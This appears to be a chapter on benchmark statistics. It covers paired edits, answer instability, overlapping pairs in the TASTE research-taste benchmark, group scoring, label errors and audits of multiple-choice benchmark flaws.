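A test with only original items cannot distinguish a model that follows the meaning from one that repeats its answer after an edit or one that switches its answer after any edit. Adding partners with the opposite label exposes the model that repeats its answer, but the one that switches would still get full marks. Adding partners with the same label instead leaves the repeating model undetected. The test needs both kinds of pair to identify the model that follows the meaning.

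Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Beyond Local Accuracy*. A test can identify a property, such as following the meaning, only if any two rules that differ in that property also differ in at least one answer the test collects. If a test doesn't meet this condition, collecting more data of the same kind can't fix it.

Their own test uses small logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Only one of the seven answering rules they list follows the logic in every condition. Some of the others depend on which letter stands for which answer, and some work only when the model writes its choice or only when evaluators compare the probabilities it gives to the options. Three versions of a problem, six ways of assigning letters to answers and two ways of reading the response give 36 observations.

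All seven rules produce the same result on the original items alone. After the evaluator adds edits that change the answer, three faulty rules are still indistinguishable from the correct one. Adding edits that keep the answer reduces that number to two, adding the second way of reading responses reduces it to one, and adding the remaining letter assignments reduces it to zero. Removing any of these four additions from the full design makes at least one faulty rule indistinguishable from the correct one again.

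The full design still uses more observations than it needs. Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest set that detects each faulty rule at least once, and two observations were enough. One combines an edit that changes the answer with a written choice, and the other combines an edit that keeps the answer with a comparison of probabilities. The letter assignments must also suit the rules being tested.

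They then tested two language models. The models got 62.0% of the originals right. They got both the original and the changed version right, and kept their answer when the edit made no difference, in only 32.4% of cases. Some gap is inevitable because the second figure requires three successes instead of one, but a gap this large shows that accuracy on the originals is a poor measure of how the models respond to edits.

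The audit covers only the rules on its list. In this test, the edits that change the answer replace a fact, while the edits that keep it add an unrelated one. A rule that changes its answer when a fact is replaced, but not when one is added, could therefore pass without following the logic. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of edit differ in type, length and wording, and do not claim that their test isolates the effect of meaning.

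### Unstable answers

A split pair may reflect an unstable answer rather than a reaction to the edit. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before benchmark questions. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts, then subtracted the changes expected from random variation between runs.

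GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, stayed at 78.0%, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced these figures to 1.3 and 6.4 points. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect on other models.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. So if many models make errors on the same context, this kind of instability is unlikely to be the cause. For a single model, Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to run each item several times before drawing strong conclusions from one answer.

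Random changes that affect each item separately also move the counts in a table of pairs towards those expected from independent errors, so they can hide an excess of split pairs but tend not to create one. With same-label pairs, the analyst can measure this random variation by asking the model the identical question twice and counting the split pairs that result. Only split pairs beyond that count are evidence that the model reacted to the edit.

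### Chance findings and missing data

Testing many clusters produces false alarms for the same reason that calculating Q3 for many pairs does. If a model's errors are independent and the analyst tests 100 clusters with a 5% threshold, about five will look unusual. To correct for this, the analyst can record the most extreme cluster in each shuffle and count a real cluster as unusual only if it is more extreme than 95% of these. The analyst can also search for patterns in half of the clusters and test them on the other half.

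Analysts often cannot look for shared structure in a model's errors because developers publish only the total score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation requires results for every item. They compare a benchmark average to an exam average reported without the evidence needed to check the questions. They say existing analyses are typically isolated and hard to reproduce because nobody releases item-level results consistently and on a large scale. To address this, they have started OpenEval, a public collection of such results.

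Evaluation software already stores each prediction, as Degtiarev and colleagues point out, but leaderboards then reduce the predictions to one number. The checks an analyst can run depend on what the data files contain. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* provides results for 71 models on 13,868 MMLU questions, but records only whether each answer was right or wrong. That is enough to calculate item statistics and count split pairs. Checking whether models chose the same wrong option, as Yue and Vance did, also requires the answers themselves.

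## What happened in a benchmark built from 92 overlapping pairs?

TASTE, the benchmark in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, has 92 items but only 50 proposals. Four proposals account for 40 of the items. By the usual formula, which treats the items as independent, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. If a single guess about each of the four frequent proposals decided every pair containing that proposal, the range would be about 27% to 73%. All 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%.

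### How researchers' scores became gold labels

Nobody can check directly which proposal would lead to better research, so Baig and colleagues used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. They began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after deployment. A system built on the same model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

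Four of the ten researchers read each set of three proposals. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone outside the discussion only 53% of the time. Afterward, the figure was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence.

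Any two proposals that the same researcher had scored could form a pair, even if they answered different questions. Baig and colleagues kept a pair if the researcher was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion and the scores were at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs. The gold label for each pair is that one researcher's preference.

### Why four proposals appeared so often

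Requiring a two-point gap means that proposals with unusual scores appear in more pairs. If a researcher gives one proposal a 5 and forty others a 3, forty pairs have a large enough gap, and all of them contain the proposal with the 5. In TASTE, four proposals appeared in 21, 21, 36 and 40 of the 166 pairs. At least one of the four was in 114 pairs, or 69%.

The same requirement links the gold labels. Among one researcher's pairs, a proposal scored 4 or 5 always wins, because no score can be two points higher, and one scored 1 or 2 always loses. Only a proposal scored 3 can win one pair and lose another.

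Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. They first dropped the four pairs that contained two of the frequent proposals. For each frequent proposal, they then kept the ten pairs with the largest score gaps and broke ties by identification number.

The cap also made the benchmark less dependent on one researcher, who had supplied 110 of the 166 gold labels. This researcher had supplied the labels for 72 of the 74 pairs that the cap removed, so the frequent proposals arose mostly from one person's scores. The same researcher still supplied 38 of the final 92 labels, or 41%, and five of the other nine researchers supplied the rest.

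To estimate how well people would do on the test, Baig and colleagues compared the gold labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who gave the label. They drew a score for each proposal separately, often from two different people, and checked which proposal scored higher. The result agreed with the gold label on 77% of the 85 pairs that were not tied.

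The human agreement figure depends on which pairs the cap removes. When Baig and colleagues chose the ten pairs for each frequent proposal at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%. Their actual rule did not use agreement to select pairs and also gave 77%, so there is no sign that they picked a favourable set. A stricter comparison uses only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on these pairs in their summary of the work, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify.

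### How wide is the error bar?

Each model gave the probability that the researcher had preferred one proposal to the other. Baig and colleagues averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the motivating question. They counted the proposal with the higher average probability as the model's answer.

If the 92 pairs were independent, a guessing model's score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 points, and 95% of scores would fall within 10.2 points of chance. Baig and colleagues report intervals of about this width and warn that having so few pairs makes it difficult to compare models. The intervals would be wider if they accounted for the fact that some pairs share a proposal.

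A worst case for the four frequent proposals assumes that the model is either right about all ten of a proposal's pairs or wrong about all ten, with equal probability. It also assumes that the model's opinions of the four are independent of one another, and that the other 52 pairs are independent too. One independent pair adds 0.25 to the variance of the number of right answers, while ten pairs that stand or fall together add 0.25 × 10², or 25. The total is

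4 × 25 + 52 × 0.25 = 113.

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, 10.6 pairs or 11.6 percentage points, so 95% of scores fall within about 23 points of chance. The test would be as informative as 19 independent pairs.

The published scores suggest that the worst case is too pessimistic. In that case, a model would get 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 of the frequent proposals' pairs right. Subtracting each model's right answers on the other 52 pairs from its total gives about 23 for Claude Fable 5, 27 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models' opinions of the frequent proposals did not decide all their answers on these pairs. But a weaker link would still matter, because a correlation of 0.3 among each frequent proposal's ten pairs would give a range of about 15 points either side of chance.

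In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic. The 52 remaining pairs also overlap, because their 104 places are filled by at most 46 different proposals. A model that misunderstands the taste of the researcher who supplied 38 labels could also lose points on many pairs that share no proposals.

If a model reversed its opinion of a proposal that appears in ten of the 92 pairs, and all ten answers changed with it, its score would move by 10.9 points. That is more than most of the differences between models' scores, and about the gap between Fable 5, which came first with 60%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came thirteenth with 49%.

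The risk is greater when models never see two proposals together. In one experiment, Baig and colleagues asked models to score each proposal on its own and then compared the scores. A proposal's score counts in every pair it belongs to, so misjudging one proposal can make ten items wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did particularly badly in this format, and much of its error came from proposals that appear in more than one pair.

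### The 52 pairs without the frequent proposals

Baig and colleagues also reported scores on the 52 pairs that contain none of the four frequent proposals. The last column of the table can be calculated approximately from the other two.

| | All 92 pairs | 52 pairs without a frequent proposal | 40 pairs with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 77% | 70% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 62% | 57% |
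| Kimi K3 | 59% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 45% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 40% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 56% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 29% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 27% | 59% |

Sixteen of the 19 models scored lower without the frequent proposals, and the average score fell from 52% to 44%. Only Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 scored higher. Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model, dropped from joint fourth place to joint fourteenth, while Opus 5 rose from joint eleventh to second. Baig and colleagues note that Haiku's surprisingly good results seem to come from the frequent proposals.

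Fable 5's gap to the human estimate also shrank, from 17 points on the full test to about 8 on the smaller one, while the average model's gap stayed at about 25 points. Fable 5's 62% is still compatible with guessing, because guessing would give a range of 36% to 64% even with 52 fully independent pairs.

Overlap is only one possible reason for these shifts. For each frequent proposal, the cap kept the pairs with the largest score gaps, and people agree more often when the gap is large, so these 40 pairs may be easier. Most models may also have happened to share the researchers' opinion of two or three of the four proposals. A model that was right about three of them and wrong about the fourth would score 75% on the 40 pairs, close to what Grok 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored. Four proposals are too few to tell these explanations apart.

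### Why did so many models score near or below 50%?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% on the full test is within the range of guessing. Its 27% on the smaller test is harder to explain by guessing. If the 52 pairs were independent, a guessing model would score that far from 50%, in either direction, about once in 840 tests. The chance that at least one of 19 guessing models would do so is about 2%. Because the 52 pairs overlap, such a score is more likely than these figures, but nobody has published how much more likely.

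The standard TASTE prompt contains no gold labels, so leakage between related items cannot explain the scores below chance. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which also rules out a fixed preference for the first proposal. Disputed gold labels would only pull a good model's score towards 50%. They also explain little of Fable 5's shortfall, because it scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the outside researchers' scores supported the gold label.

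A model could score below 50% if it has a consistent preference that conflicts with the researchers', because nothing in TASTE balances the pairs against such preferences. Baig and colleagues looked for these preferences by asking five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' choices correlated with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the gold labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty correlated more strongly with the gold labels (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to their choices.

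The models could apparently recognise a quality that the researchers valued but gave it little weight, so a low score on TASTE is poor evidence that a model understands nothing about the proposals. A low score shows that the model's choices differed from those of particular researchers, and for 41% of the items, from those of a single researcher. If a new model scored slightly below 40% on the full test, its score would fall outside the ordinary range for guessing but well inside the range that accounts for overlap between pairs.

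### Changes to the prompt

The overlap also complicates experiments that test the same model under different conditions. Baig and colleagues list the small number of pairs and their "limited independence" among the limitations of their work, and conclude that such experiments can yield only limited information.

In one experiment, the models were shown how the researchers had scored other proposals. The data were split by motivating question instead of by pair, so that no proposal in a test item appeared among that item's examples. Adding the examples to the scoring guidelines raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% and lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Opus 5's drop amounts to about nine pairs, and a single proposal that appears in many pairs could account for a larger change.

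The evidence that Fable 5 benefits from more reasoning is stronger. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It gained the same 12 points when it scored proposals one at a time. It also improved on the 52 pairs without the four frequent proposals, which a change in how it judged one of those four cannot explain. However, the three results are not independent, because they share many of the same proposals and gold labels.

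### Two answers to the same question

In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answer the same motivating question. People found these pairs no harder than the others, with outside researchers agreeing with the gold label on 82% of them, compared with 76% of the rest. Most models did much worse on them, especially when the prompt included the question.

| | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden |
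|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 47% | 69% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% | 59% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 39% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% | 49% | 49% |

Hiding the question raised these five models' scores by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs and did not change their average score on the other 74. Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. The researchers and the models had the same guidelines, which were to ignore this and judge the proposal itself, because every proposal answered its question well enough.

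The five models' written justifications support this explanation. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 read them and decide whether each choice rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question. It decided that 42% did when the two proposals shared a question, but only 5% when they had different questions. The results from hiding the question are more direct evidence than these classifications.

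Attention to the question would not by itself produce scores as low as 22%, because a model that always chose the more direct answer would score 50% if that answer were the better proposal half the time. The low scores suggest that the researchers tended to prefer the less direct answer, possibly because a direct answer seems less original. In a discussion that Baig and colleagues summarise, a researcher marked down a proposal for "just executing the prompt".

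Hiding the question brought most models' scores back up to about 50%, still far below the human figure. It seems to have removed a preference that was lowering their scores, without revealing any skill on these pairs.

Even these conclusions are tentative, because there are only 18 pairs. Each pair is worth 5.6 points, so the average gain of 17 points amounts to three pairs. Independent guesses would usually score between about 27% and 73%, a range that includes Fable 5's 31%. Sixteen of the 19 models did better with the question hidden, but they all judged the same 18 pairs, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would do on new ones. Some pairs may also share a proposal, since the three proposals for one question can form up to three pairs.

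## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Capping each proposal at ten pairs made TASTE less dependent on four proposals, but Baig and colleagues lost 74 of their 166 pairs. Other repairs also require money, reduce precision or discard usable items, and some create a new artefact while removing an old one.

### One item per context

When every item has its own context, the ordinary error bar is correct and no item can reveal another's answer. But the benchmark's author has to find or write a new passage for every question, and a benchmark with a few questions per passage is often more precise for the same money.

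Suppose a passage costs $10, a question costs $1 and the budget is $3,300. The table assumes an accuracy of 80% and an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3.

| Questions per passage | Passages | Questions | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 220 | 1,100 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 110 | 2,200 | 328 | 2.2 points |

Survey statisticians have a formula for the best number of questions per context:

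*m* = √((*c*/*q*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

where *c* is the cost of a context and *q* the cost of a question. In this example it gives 4.8. If a passage cost no more than a question, it would give 1.5, so the author should write only one or two questions per passage.

Removing questions from an existing benchmark is harder to justify. Keeping one question per passage would leave 588 of DROP's 9,622 questions and raise the standard error in Miller's example from 1.34 points to about 1.8. The test would cost one-sixteenth as much to run, but an evaluator who can afford to run every question is better off keeping them all and using clustered standard errors. Keeping one item per context also rules out opposite-label pairs, which protect against cues in the shared text.

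### Caps and weights

A cap on how many items may share a context can improve precision even though it discards data. The earlier example was a test with 20 items about one passage and one item about each of 80 others. If ρ is 0.3, its 100 items give only as much precision as 47 independent ones. Cutting the long passage to five items leaves 85 items, which give as much precision as 79 independent ones. The 15 discarded items added little new information and raised that passage's share of the total score to a fifth.

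Weighting does slightly better and discards nothing. If each of the 20 answers counts as about 0.15 of an item, the effective sample size is 83. But the weights depend on an estimate of ρ, and a weighted score is harder to check than a plain percentage.

A cap also needs a rule for choosing which items to keep. Choosing them at random avoids the risk, present in TASTE, of keeping only the easiest items from each capped context.

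### Balanced labels and positions

Balancing the gold labels brings a model that always gives the same answer down to chance, and balancing the position of the correct option does the same for a model that always picks the first one. Shuffling the options takes almost no extra work, but removing the effect of position from each item, and not just from the average, requires running every item in several orders. With four options, putting the correct one in each position once quadruples the number of answers the model has to give.

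Balancing the answers across a whole test can still leave cues within each type of question, as VQA showed. Pairing each item with a closely matched one that has the opposite label protects better against cues, but the benchmark's author has to write the matching items.

A balanced test can also misrepresent how well a program works in ordinary use. Suppose a program correctly labels 90% of harmful comments and 95% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 92.5%. But if only 2% of real comments are harmful, then out of 1,000 comments it will flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. Evaluators can solve this by reporting accuracy separately for each label, so that users can work out the results for their own mix of comments.

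### Filtering out the guessable items

*Adversarial filtering* removes the items that a chosen model finds easy. Sakaguchi and colleagues used a version called AFLite on WinoGrande, their collection of about 44,000 Winograd schemas. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 items, set those aside, and used the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. They then repeated three steps:

1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random selection of the items, and have each one predict the labels of the items it did not see.
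2. Calculate, for each item, how many of these predictions were right.
3. Remove up to 500 of the most predictable items, as long as at least 75% of the predictions for them were right.

Only 12,282 items remained after filtering. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test after training, compared with 94.0% for people, so models still had room to improve on a task that had looked nearly solved.

The main objection to this filtering is that it tunes the test against one family of models. In an extreme case, two equally good models each get 80% of items right, and their errors are unrelated. If the test's author keeps only the items that one model got wrong, that model scores 0% and the other still scores 80%. AFLite is gentler because it uses simple classifiers, but these still work from RoBERTa's representation of the text. AFLite may therefore miss cues that another model can use, and it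 may remove items that are merely easy. It also broke up some of the pairs that had controlled for shared cues.

Benchmark developers now often filter questions with leading models instead. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and its organisers rejected any question that an AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Such a filter favours questions with wrong gold labels, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. If 3% of the candidate questions have wrong labels and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps a fifth of the sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones, so about 13% of the finished test is faulty. Later checks that focused on the exam's chemistry and biology questions found error rates of 18% to 29%.

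### Scoring whole groups

Group scoring extends pair accuracy to larger sets of related items. An early example is ETHICS, a 2020 dataset of moral judgments, where some parts required a model to classify every scenario in a group correctly. For four yes-or-no items, this lowers the chance level from 50% to about 6%. Group scoring also simplifies the statistics, because each group contributes a single result. If the groups are unrelated, the ordinary error bar is correct again.

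*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, or 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

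The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but passed an average of 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%, and the weakest model had 18.6%. Given four tries, each of the five best models solved every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy does not show how unreliable the models are.

The score drops partly because passing a family takes 16 right answers instead of one. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would pass only about 70% of families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. It failed about ten and got very roughly 30% of the answers in those wrong. From the two scores together, a user can conclude that the model is dependable on most of these tasks and erratic on a small number. Many of the difficult tasks involve pictures.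 Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects.

According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and their average accuracy was 90.8%. The comparison with humans needs care because this average, which is lower than Astra's, is for single attempts. If people's errors were independent, a person would get four such prompts right only 68% of the time.

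Kelly and colleagues also filtered the exam, keeping a seed prompt only if at least one of five models made an error in four tries. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a prompt that only OpenAI's models tended to get wrong was less likely to be kept. This may have helped OpenAI's newer models, which ranked first and second on single tries. Because of the filter, the scores also understate how often models succeed on easy questions in general.

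Group scoring requires many answers from each model and is less precise than item scoring. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each prompt, or 3,264 per model, but the score is calculated from only 136 families, so a score of 85.8% has a standard error of about 3 points. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, which is the right method for this design. The organisers keep 432 of the prompts private, so outsiders can check the wording and labels of only 112.

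### How wrong labels lower group scores

If one gold label in a group is wrong, a model that answers every item correctly fails the whole group. If 3% of labels are wrong and the errors fall at random, the probability that all four labels in a group are right is 0.97⁴, so a perfect model would score about 88.5% on average.

| Share of wrong labels | Perfect model, single items | Perfect model, pairs | Perfect model, groups of four |
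|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| 3% | 97% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 90.3% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 81.0% | 65.6% |

How much wrong labels lower a group score depends on how they are distributed. If 3% of labels are wrong and a model must answer all four questions in a group correctly, a perfect model scores 97% when the wrong labels fill whole groups, perhaps because the question writer misread a photograph. It scores 88% when no group contains more than one. Repeating a prompt makes no difference, because the label is wrong every time.

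Label errors also narrow the gaps between models. With 3% wrong labels in groups of four, a perfect model loses 11.5 points, while a model that would pass half the groups if all labels were correct loses about 6. For a perfect model to score at least 95% on such groups, at most 1.3% of items can have wrong labels. MMLU, with an estimated 6.5% of questions faulty, would far exceed that limit.

Astra's score of 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam suggests a limit on how many labels are wrong. If more than about 2% were wrong and the errors were scattered at random, even a perfect model would be expected to score below 92.4%. But an error rate of 1% would explain about half of Astra's failures, which would leave little room for better models to score higher.

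### An audit of twelve benchmarks

Wrong labels are one of several flaws that authors can introduce while writing or repairing items. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built software that uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw in multiple-choice questions:

- *Contamination* means that the question appears online with its answer, in the same or nearly the same words.
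- A *shortcut* means that models can pick the right option without the question, and that the question they infer from the options does not match the real one.
- *Writing errors* are violations of 19 rules that educators use, such as making every wrong option plausible and having exactly one right answer.

The software's verdicts were compared with 8,042 human judgments. On questions from AI benchmarks, the best automated judges agreed with people on 82% of verdicts about both shortcuts and writing errors. Agreement on contamination was lower, at 71%, mostly because the search missed questions that people could find online. The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks.

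| | Found online | Shortcut | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From student exams* | | | |
| AQuA | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| ARC | 39% | 6% | 43% |
| MMLU | 45% | 9% | 64% |
| SAT | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| *From other sources* | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | 6% | 4% | 96% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 4% | 21% | 90% |
| PIQA | 5% | 20% | 93% |
| QASC | 6% | 4% | 97% |
| SocialIQA | 0% | 23% | 95% |
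| SuperGPQA | 6% | 10% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 6% | 97% |

Educators regard a question with two or more writing errors as unacceptable. By that standard, questions from student exams were much better than those written by crowd workers or machines, but they were also more likely to be online, often on study-aid sites. Some of the question-writing rules don't fit AI benchmarks well. HellaSwag, for example, gives a model the start of a text and several possible continuations, so its items contain no question in the usual sense.

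The 6% figure for shortcuts in TruthfulQA is probably too low. Models answered 83% of its questions correctly from the options alone, but Balepur and colleagues did not count a correct answer as a shortcut if the model also guessed the question. The options usually reveal the topic, so a model can guess the question and still choose its answer by looking for the odd one out. Turner's rules, which ignore the question, picked the right option about 80% of the time.

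### What the flaws did to scores

Balepur and colleagues tested ten language models on the same questions. Average accuracy was 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 83% on the others. Accuracy was lower on the flawed questions in all eleven benchmarks that contained both kinds. Badly written questions may also be harder for other reasons, so the errors may not explain the whole gap.

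Accuracy averaged 81% on questions that appeared online and 76% on the rest, but this gap is weaker evidence of an effect from contamination than it seems. Online questions had higher accuracy in only four of the twelve benchmarks, and two of those four, HellaSwag and SocialIQA, had almost no online questions. Most of the support comes from MMLU, where accuracy was 85% on online questions and 75% on the rest. Average accuracy was 77% with or without shortcuts.

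Removing questions that were online or had shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing those with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranking less. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge whose assessments of writing errors in these benchmarks best matched people's. If a judge tends to flag questions that it has trouble answering, removing them will raise its own score.

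### Repairs that added new flaws

The audit included revised versions of two benchmarks, and each revision worked as intended but made something else worse. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU and includes additional wrong options written by a language model. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%, but the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share in which a supposedly wrong option was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the gold label is "zero" and one of the new wrong options is "does not change". A model can choose a correct option and still be marked wrong, so some of the added difficulty is spurious.

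GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection of questions from HellaSwag. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of clearly different length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between the text and the options rose from 68% to 79%, possibly because the selection was automatic.

Asking a language model to correct the errors only partly worked. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA questions and a list of each question's errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error. Anyone who repairs a benchmark should therefore repeat the whole audit, including the checks for flaws the repair did not target.

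### What benchmark reports contain now

Few authors report enough for a reader to judge these trade-offs. Statistical tests are rare, and Bean and colleagues found a comparison with human performance in only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Their review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Practice may have improved since then.

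They make eight recommendations: authors should define the ability under test, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the claim that the test is valid. By error analysis they mean checking whether failures are associated with something other than the ability under test, such as trouble with the answer format. They apply the recommendations to GSM8K as an example and find that its creators did no error analysis, although later researchers used one to improve their models.

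Bean and colleagues advise authors to test several phrasings of a question, because models are sensitive to wording. These phrasings form a cluster, but the statistical part of the checklist covers sample size and uncertainty but not clustering. An author could follow all of the advice and still publish error bars that are too narrow because they aren't clustered.

A report on a clustered benchmark therefore needs further information, which the table lists with invented figures for a true-or-false reading test.

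| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of contexts, and how many items share each | 600 items about 100 passages, six per passage |
| Label structure | 300 opposite-label pairs, so half the gold labels are "true" |
| Quality of the labels | Experts rechecked 200 labels and found two wrong |
| Item score, with chance level | 84% (chance 50%) |
| Group score, with chance level | 71% of pairs (chance 25%) |
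| Error bar clustered by context | Standard error of the item score 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 if the items were independent |
| Partial-input baseline, and how the analyst ran it | 58% for a model trained and tested without the passages, with each passage's items kept in one fold |
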